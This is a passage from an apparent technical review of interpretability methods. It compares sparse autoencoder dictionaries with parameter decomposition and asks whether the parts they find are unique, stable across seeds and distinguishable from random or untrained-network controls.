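The experiment is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often share simpler components, but it does not show that these components are the true parts. The second dictionary explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained, and it relied on a sparsity assumption of its own. A direction that can be divided might also still matter as a whole to the network. If some weights retrieve facts specifically about Einstein, a researcher explaining those facts needs an Einstein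 latent, even if its direction resembles a mixture of "scientist" and "German".

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They advise choosing a size that suits the task but give no way to identify that size in advance. For dictionaries, their finding is strong evidence against independence of result. It is weaker evidence against independence of use, because a researcher could keep several dictionaries and select latents from any of them, although this would give several overlapping lists of parts rather than one account of the network.

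### The shape a dictionary can recognise

Even with the right size and L0, a dictionary can detect only certain arrangements of concepts. Suppose a network represents object size along one direction, with small, medium and large objects at increasing distances from zero. In a TopK dictionary without offsets, multiplying an activation by any positive number doesn't change which latents have the largest values, so the same latents are active for all three sizes and only their strengths differ.

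A ReLU latent can separate large or small objects from the rest, but it cannot be active only for medium objects, because its single threshold divides a line into two pieces. A latent that responded to activations near a chosen point could isolate the medium objects.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each dictionary design assumes something about the geometry of concepts, which affects what it can detect, so changing the design can expose some concepts and hide others. An analyst who sees the design as a technical matter may still rule out certain parts by choosing it. Someone studying whether an object is large might never notice a problem that would make the same dictionary useless for studying medium-sized objects.

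### The reply from parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition guards better against combined parts, because it requires that unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Suppose a weight matrix carries each of three colours and three shapes separately. Someone could propose nine subcomponents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, and mark only the "blue square" subcomponent as needed for a blue square. That subcomponent gives the right output on its own.

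But four of the others also respond to a blue square, because each shares its colour or its shape. Leaving them on without the remainder distorts the output, so the nine pieces fail the removal test, as the four-direction version of the identity matrix did. A combined subcomponent can pass only if the network's own weights handle blue squares as a special case.

Braun and colleagues tested this defence by decomposing their 67-million-weight model with half, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use, the number active at once and the accuracy all stayed roughly the same. By contrast, transcoders used many more latents when their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 32,000. Braun and colleagues say they saw the same lack of splitting in every model they decomposed, including toy models with known mechanisms.

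This is a substantial advantage over dictionaries, because the analyst can provide spare room without creating more parts. Even the smallest run had room for 19,456 subcomponents, almost twice the 9,972 used in the main run, so the experiment doesn't show which parts the method would drop if room were short.

The parts can also change while their number stays constant. Braun and colleagues compared the directions that parts write to in small and large decompositions. In one comparison of transcoders, 57.0 per cent of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger. For parameter decomposition, only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents had more than one match.

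They read the second figure as evidence against splitting. However, subcomponents from different runs generally had low similarity, and a subcomponent with no match cannot show splitting, which requires several matches. Some of the difference between 57.0 and 2.7 per cent may therefore reflect unstable directions rather than an absence of splitting, so the flat count is stronger evidence against splitting.

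Parameter decomposition has made capacity much less important, but the penalties still influence where the boundaries go and can change the number of parts. Braun and colleagues warn that too small a penalty on frequently used subcomponents tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. In the earlier stochastic method, too high an importance penalty produced false splits, which largely disappeared after the researchers changed a training detail that had let masks fall slightly below zero.

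### Why a frequency penalty is needed

The frequency penalty separates unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent. In the cases that led Braun and colleagues to add it, which mechanism the subcomponent served seemed to depend on whether the activation pointed along the direction the subcomponent reads or against it. Requiring each subcomponent to have rank one had not prevented this sharing, because two mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix.

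The clearest example is a theoretical network with 64 small circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and the weights in each group add up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight subcomponents incurs the same importance penalty as one into 64, because each has one active subcomponent per input. The frequency penalty favours the decomposition into 64, which is the correct one in this case.

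In other cases, either division could be useful. Suppose a language model detects "(" and "<" by reading a different direction for each, but writes the same signal for both to indicate an open bracket. One subcomponent could handle both brackets, or each could have its own. The importance penalty is the same either way, but the frequency penalty favours two subcomponents. Someone explaining how the model detects that some bracket is open might prefer a single subcomponent, while someone explaining how it predicts the matching bracket would need two.

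Braun and colleagues give a partial justification based on description length. A frequently used subcomponent has more chances to cause errors, so its numbers must be stated more precisely, which takes more bits. They say they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice.

The penalty also depends on the size of the training batch, which is unrelated to the network. The penalty contains the logarithm of a subcomponent's total importance over the batch, so doubling the batch adds about 1 to the logarithm for any subcomponent used many times. At the published coefficients, this has the same effect as raising the importance coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0003. An analyst who doubled the batch to use faster hardware would have to lower the importance coefficient to keep the same balance.

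### Mechanisms that are always active

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. This is plausible for a mechanism that completes emoticons, but doubtful for the mechanisms a language model needs to process any text.

Their own decomposition contains such machinery. In the fourth layer's attention, one key subcomponent is needed at almost every token. It helps the model attend to the previous word and appears in the explanations of both the missing crown and the closing bracket. In the second layer, most of the attention scores involve at least one subcomponent that is always active. Another subcomponent in the fourth layer seems to act as a constant offset. Removing the rest of that layer's attention output lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the offset as well essentially destroys the prediction.

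Finding such subcomponents is useful, and removal tests can show that they matter. But the method's five loss terms don't determine how to divide them further. As with the identity matrix, replacing two rank-one pieces that the network always needs with another such pair that has the same sum would leave every term unchanged.

The frequency penalty cannot help here. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, one subcomponent needed on every token adds 32,768 × 15 to the sum. Splitting it into two that are both needed on every token doubles the penalty. If each were needed on a different half of the tokens, the penalty would be about 7 per cent lower than for the single subcomponent. The method therefore favours splitting mechanisms that work on different tokens and discourages splitting those that always work together.

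The heart and lungs both work throughout a person's life, so dividing the body by when each organ is needed would give no reason to separate them. Physiologists separate them because they move different things and have different structures. The parts of a network that are always active may also contain distinct mechanisms, but finding them would take evidence other than when they are active.

### Grouping subcomponents

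Because a mechanism may extend over several weight matrices, Braun and colleagues also group subcomponents into components, again using description length. The cost to be minimised is the sum over all groups of:

*s* × (log₂ *k* + α*r*)

Here *s* is the number of tokens at which the group is needed, *k* is the number of groups, and *r* is the number of subcomponents in the group. The term log₂ *k* is the number of bits needed to state which group is in use, so it favours fewer groups. The other term is the length of the description of everything in the group, including subcomponents that the current token may not need, so it favours small groups. The analyst sets the balance between the two terms with α.

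Braun and colleagues work out when two equally common subcomponents should merge, based on how often one is needed when the other is. The thresholds below are for about 10,000 groups.

| α | Share of uses that must coincide before merging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 60 | 90% |

Two key subcomponents in the second layer both help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If half of their uses coincided and they were equally common, they would form one component at α = 5 and two at α = 10. A grammarian interested in what these phrases have in common might prefer one component, while someone interested in the word "it" might prefer two.

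The paper says that different values of α were not tested carefully. It rarely uses groups in its analysis because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already. This limits how much the choice of α affects its results, but leaves the boundaries of whole mechanisms largely unsettled. Any reasonable value of α would also merge subcomponents that are almost always active, whatever they do. Because the method counts subcomponents as used together only when they are active at the same token, it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different tokens, such as a query at one token and the matching key at another.

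These difficulties come from the lack of an agreed measure of simplicity. Braun and colleagues want short descriptions of a network's computation, including the nonlinear steps, but their method minimises the length of the description of the weights in use, which they call a proxy. They write that they "lack a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity of a parameter subcomponent". Rank one is easy to define and works well with matrices, but a rank-one subcomponent can feed thousands of neurons in a complicated way. A better measure might lead to different boundaries even with the same data and standard of accuracy.

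### What the disentanglement theorem proves

A theorem from disentanglement, another branch of machine learning, explains why some assumption is unavoidable. Researchers in this field try to learn the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the size and brightness of objects in pictures, without labels for those factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved the theorem, which sets a limit on this kind of learning, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

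The theorem applies to data generated from two or more independent factors with a continuous probability distribution. There are infinitely many ways to transform these factors, without losing information, into new ones with the same distribution, such that every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. The same data could therefore have come from either set of factors, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which.

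The simplest case has two independent factors, *a* and *b*, that both follow a standard bell curve. The quantities (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If *a* is size and *b* is brightness, a learner who sees only pictures has no statistical reason to prefer size and brightness to these two mixtures.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. With suitable assumptions, the answer can be unique. For example, if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is normally distributed, then by a classical result the factors can be recovered apart from their order and scale.

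Sparse dictionaries rely on assumptions of this kind, namely that directions add linearly and that most latents are zero. The theorem doesn't apply directly to latents that are exactly zero on many inputs, because their distribution isn't continuous, so it doesn't prove that dictionaries can't find unique features. The evidence that they can't comes from experiments such as stitching, and from cases like the coloured shapes, where the sparsity assumption selects the wrong description.

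The theorem applies even less directly to parameter decomposition. The learner in the theorem has to infer hidden factors from data alone, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight and test the effect of removing any piece. The researcher can therefore rule out many alternatives that the learner never could. For example, if a later layer uses *a* and *b* separately, the researcher can see this in the weights and use the removal test to reject parts based on their sum and difference.

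The remaining alternatives have a different cause from those in the theorem, where one set of factors really did generate the data and the learner lacks the information to identify it. When two rank-one pieces are needed on every input, the researcher already knows their sum exactly and can predict what the network will do with it, but has no reason to call one pair, rather than another, the parts. More data of the same kind would not provide a reason. A researcher could look at which later mechanisms use each direction, but would then have to decide which of those mechanisms to explain.

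## Whether repeated runs and random controls support the parts found

Dictionary learning and parameter decomposition both start from random numbers, which depend on a seed. Repeating a run with a new seed, while keeping the data, the loss, the penalties and the size of the decomposition the same, tests whether those choices are enough to determine which parts are found. Random controls test whether a decomposition that couldn't have found the network's real parts would score just as well.

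### What agreement between runs can show

Two training runs could produce dictionaries that agree perfectly on a latent that merges two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no unsupervised reconstruction loss can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Similarly, suppose two mechanics study identical bicycles whose riders always stop with both brakes. Each mechanic will find one braking mechanism with four parts, but their agreement doesn't show that the two brakes are one mechanism, because neither saw a rider use only one brake.

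Agreement between seeds shows that the data, loss, penalties and size together determine which parts the method finds. To show that the parts don't depend on those settings, the method must also find them when the settings are changed within reason. If seeds disagree under the same settings, the method is unlikely to find the same parts under different ones, unless the runs differ only in some way that doesn't matter.

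Runs can also agree because of something they share by accident. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, discuss an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers using the GemmaScope dictionaries. The GemmaScope team told them that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same seed, so the shared starting weights may partly explain the good matches.

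### How many latents return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small public language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

A dictionary's latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires deciding which latents correspond. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

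Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard. After seven more dictionaries were trained with other seeds, an average of about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. Some latents might therefore remain unique to one run however many dictionaries are trained. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared only 30 per cent of their latents.

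Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description distinguished texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never have found the citation latent.

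Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss's many local optima, since training from different starting points leads to different ones. In their other experiments, longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same level of sparsity.

### How the score changes the verdict

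A simpler way to compare dictionaries is to find each latent's most similar counterpart, even if several latents choose the same one. Suppose the first dictionary has latents A and B, and the second has P and Q, with these similarities:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If features A and B from one run can both be matched with P from another, the average similarity is 0.85 and both pass a threshold of 0.7. Under one-to-one pairing, the best arrangement matches A with P and B with Q, so the average is 0.60 and only A passes. The simpler rule, which allows both to match P, counts a feature that split in two as a complete success. In Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, however, the choice of rule made almost no difference to the proportion of latents counted as shared.

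The choice between reporting an average and reporting the share above a threshold can matter more. If 42 per cent of latents have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.60, the average is 0.75, which sounds much better than 42 per cent. If the rest have a similarity of 0.30, the average falls to 0.57, but the share above the threshold is still 42 per cent.

Both kinds of score usually count every latent equally, although some latents are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries, each with thousands of latents, and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, though many unshared latents were also quite active. Weighting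 latents by activity would therefore probably make the dictionaries look more alike, but it would also hide disagreement about rare latents, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

### The case for consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can make dictionaries much more consistent and should treat this as a priority. Otherwise, anyone who trains a new dictionary has to interpret its latents from scratch, and nobody else can easily replicate a finding about a particular latent. They measure consistency by the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

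*consistency* = (1/*n*) × the largest possible sum of |*aᵢ*·*bⱼ*| / (‖*aᵢ*‖‖*bⱼ*‖)

Here *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are paired decoder directions, and *n* is the number of pairs. TopK dictionaries trained on a language model's activations reached a consistency score of about 0.80. When consistency was higher, the descriptions of paired latents were also more similar, so the score seems to reflect something about the latents' meaning.

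This figure doesn't contradict the 42 per cent finding, because an average and a share above a threshold measure different things. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match as well. Differences in dictionary size and training could explain some of the remaining gap.

A theorem gives some reason to expect repeated runs to agree. Suppose that, in each of two dictionaries, no two different combinations of up to *k* latents produce the same activation. If both dictionaries exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied sample of activations, using at most *k* latents for each, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. This holds even when there are more latents than dimensions. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK dictionary encourages the conditions the theorem requires.

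Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions, because they leave some reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes a very large sample. For *d* latents with *k* active at once, the number of activations is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents from *d*. That is 940,800 activations for 16 latents with three active, and a 220-digit number for 32,768 latents with 32 active. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

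Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They used 50,000 examples, far fewer than in the theorem's sample. TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ones. Agreement between seeds rose and fell with accuracy, which suggests that agreement could serve as a proxy for accuracy when the true features are unknown.

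In this main test, the dictionaries had the correct number of latents and the correct *k*, and every feature was equally common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. TopK's success on artificial data is therefore compatible with its poor overlap between seeds on real activations.

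Runs can also agree without being accurate when *k* is too low. Every run could learn the same latent, a mix of two features that often occur together, and the agreement score would be 1.

Zhang and Wang object that researchers often ask for uniqueness and stability without first saying what the latents are for. Two laboratories that want to share descriptions of latents need consistent dictionaries. A researcher who uses one dictionary to choose experiments on one model may not need consistency, because the experiments can succeed even if another seed would have led to different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds while treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

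### Agreement between parameter decompositions

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) repeated their decomposition of the 67-million-weight model with five seeds. For each object in one run, they found the most similar object in another, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| Objects compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
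| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.35 |

Some similarity would appear by chance, because each subcomponent is matched to the most similar of many candidates. For untrained subcomponents, the average similarity was 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents. The trained runs are far above this baseline, so they find some of the same structure. But a similarity of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, which is a long way from a match.

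The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because two rank-one matrices are similar only if both their directions are. Their similarity is the product of the two:

*similarity of whole subcomponents* = *similarity of written directions* × *similarity of read directions*

If the read and written directions each had a similarity of 0.5, the whole subcomponents would have a similarity of 0.25. Comparing the directions separately can also overstate how well subcomponents match, because a subcomponent's written direction may be closest to that of one counterpart and its read direction to that of another.

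An average of 0.48 could mean that 40 per cent of the directions matched perfectly and the rest only at the chance level of 0.13, or that every direction had a mediocre match. In the first case, researchers could use the many reproducible parts, but in the second, no part would be reliable. Researchers need the whole distribution to tell which case is closer to the truth.

For transcoders, agreement depends strongly on the loss. Single-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to reproduce activations and 0.44 when trained to reproduce the network's output. With an output loss, different combinations of layers can produce the same prediction. Parameter decomposition also uses an output loss, and its agreement is slightly better than that of transcoders trained with one.

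Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. They suspect that many different decompositions could all describe a network faithfully, because networks learn easily partly because they have many equally good solutions. They would like more agreement between seeds but care more about faithfulness. That priority is reasonable for predicting or editing the network, but it means giving up the claim that the method finds the only correct set of parts.

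### Why targeted runs agree more closely

Vigouroux and Sharkey compared two seeds of their targeted decomposition of the same model, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They paired the subcomponents in use by how similar their whole rank-one matrices were, then compared the directions within each pair. As a baseline, they replaced the second decomposition with an untrained one.

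The reported agreement is strong overall. The directions that subcomponents read were especially similar, while those written by the query and key matrices in attention agreed less well. The overall agreement is encouraging because the same pairing has to work for both the read and write directions.

But the task was also much easier. The two prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so each matrix receives only five different activations from the target data, which leaves the runs fewer ways to differ. The method also merges mechanisms that always work together on these prompts, so two seeds can agree closely on merged parts that a broader sample would separate.

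### Five causes of mismatch

Vigouroux and Sharkey list five reasons why two decompositions might contain different subcomponents, and consider only some of them undesirable. The most serious is that a decomposition may be unfaithful, producing the right output by a computation unrelated to the network's own. Two runs could then produce different substitute computations. Worst-case masks are meant to prevent this, but they can't rule it out completely, because longer searches can still find masks that badly disrupt the full-data decomposition.

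Another cause is drift, where a decomposition has the right structure but its directions have shifted. Suppose a query and a key in the original network both write the direction (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. If the decomposition rotates both by 30 degrees, the dot product is still 1. Combining the rotated query with the original key gives only 0.87, so masks that mix original and decomposed weights should expose the rotation. Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found less agreement in the directions written by queries and keys, which suggests that some drift remains. This drift has little effect on an explanation of which parts interact, but it could spoil an edit that depends on the exact direction.

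Mismatches between runs can be harmless when a mechanism has rank above one. Suppose one run splits the two-by-two identity matrix along the horizontal and vertical, and another splits it along the diagonals. The best similarity between the runs is 0.71 for directions and 0.50 for whole subcomponents, but both pairs of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. Only the sum could count as a part of the network, so researchers should compare sums.

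If this were the main cause of disagreement, comparing groups of subcomponents instead of single ones should have raised the score considerably. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found that it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. They hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so their groups may not have collected the right subcomponents. For now, though, the harmless explanation accounts for little of the measured difference.

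A targeted decomposition differs from a full-data one mainly because parts merge when the data is narrow. Each run can still describe the network correctly on its own target data. But the difference counts against a claim of independence of result, because the choice of data changed the parts.

The remaining cause of differences between runs is incomplete training. Two runs might reach the same answer if they were trained for longer. A unique answer would then still be possible, although the unfinished parts could mislead anyone who used them. Researchers can test for this by training longer, and Paulo and Belrose found that doing so made dictionaries overlap more. Their result doesn't show that enough training would remove the remaining differences.

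### Dictionaries with random parts

Even if repeated runs found exactly the same latents, that would not show that the latents describe the network well, so researchers also use other evidence, such as whether people can interpret the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested how strong this evidence is by training dictionaries with some parameters held at or near random values.

One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the dictionary. Another fixed the encoder directions at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. A third trained the decoder directions but kept each within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The researchers trained the dictionaries on 500 million tokens. Their main experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.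 The table gives the main results.

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted edit to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because the gaps are small, a good score on these tests does not prove that training found the right directions. The interpretability scores also come from a single run, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 may be no larger than the difference between two seeds. Good reconstruction is not proof either. On the artificial data with 3,200 features, three of the four dictionary designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features when every feature was equally common.

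The baselines are only partly random, so they may do well because they learned something real. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when to use each direction. Even with the restricted decoder's limit of 0.8, a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The baselines' success is therefore weak evidence that trained dictionaries are no better than noise, but Korznikov and colleagues claim only that passing the tests doesn't show that a decomposition is meaningful.

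Their experiment also suggests why different seeds produce different dictionaries. They had noticed that the loss of an ordinary dictionary stops improving early, while its decoder directions are still near their random starting points. If the directions stay there, they will differ between seeds. Suppose two latents start at right angles to each other and to some feature, and both turn towards that feature until their similarity with it is 0.6. Their similarity with each other is only 0.36, so they would count as unrelated under a threshold of 0.7, even though training had moved both towards the same feature.

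Comparing when latents are active, as Bricken and colleagues did with their two transformers, could reveal agreement of this kind. But most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found would probably remain, because the unshared latents usually differed in meaning from the latents they were matched with.

Testing individual latents is a more demanding standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking whether removing a latent removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. Running the same checks on a partly random dictionary would show how often a latent passes without having learned the right direction.

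### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A different control trains the dictionary as usual, but on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its dictionary can't reveal anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores don't separate the two kinds of network. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects something the network learned in training.

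A random network can yield latents that are easy to describe because it still passes on patterns in its input. If the word "Paris" always enters as the same list of numbers, it will tend to leave a recognisable trace in the activations. A dictionary could give that trace its own latent, and a language model would easily describe the latent as responding to "Paris". The description would be correct, but it would be about the text rather than the network. Chughtai and Bushnaq's distinction between features of the activations and features of the model predicts this kind of result.

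Defenders can answer that a trained network's dictionary might also contain more abstract latents, and that an average score doesn't measure abstraction. They can also cite evidence that this control doesn't weaken, such as Bricken and colleagues' ablation of their latent for Arabic script. An untrained network can't predict Arabic, so its latents couldn't pass the same test.

Parameter decomposition needs controls of this kind too. Splitting the weights along random directions would be a weak control, because almost every piece would respond to almost every input, and few could be removed without changing the output. Applying the full method to an untrained network would be more informative. If the resulting subcomponents were as sparse and as easy to describe as the trained network's, neither property would be good evidence that the method had found learned mechanisms.
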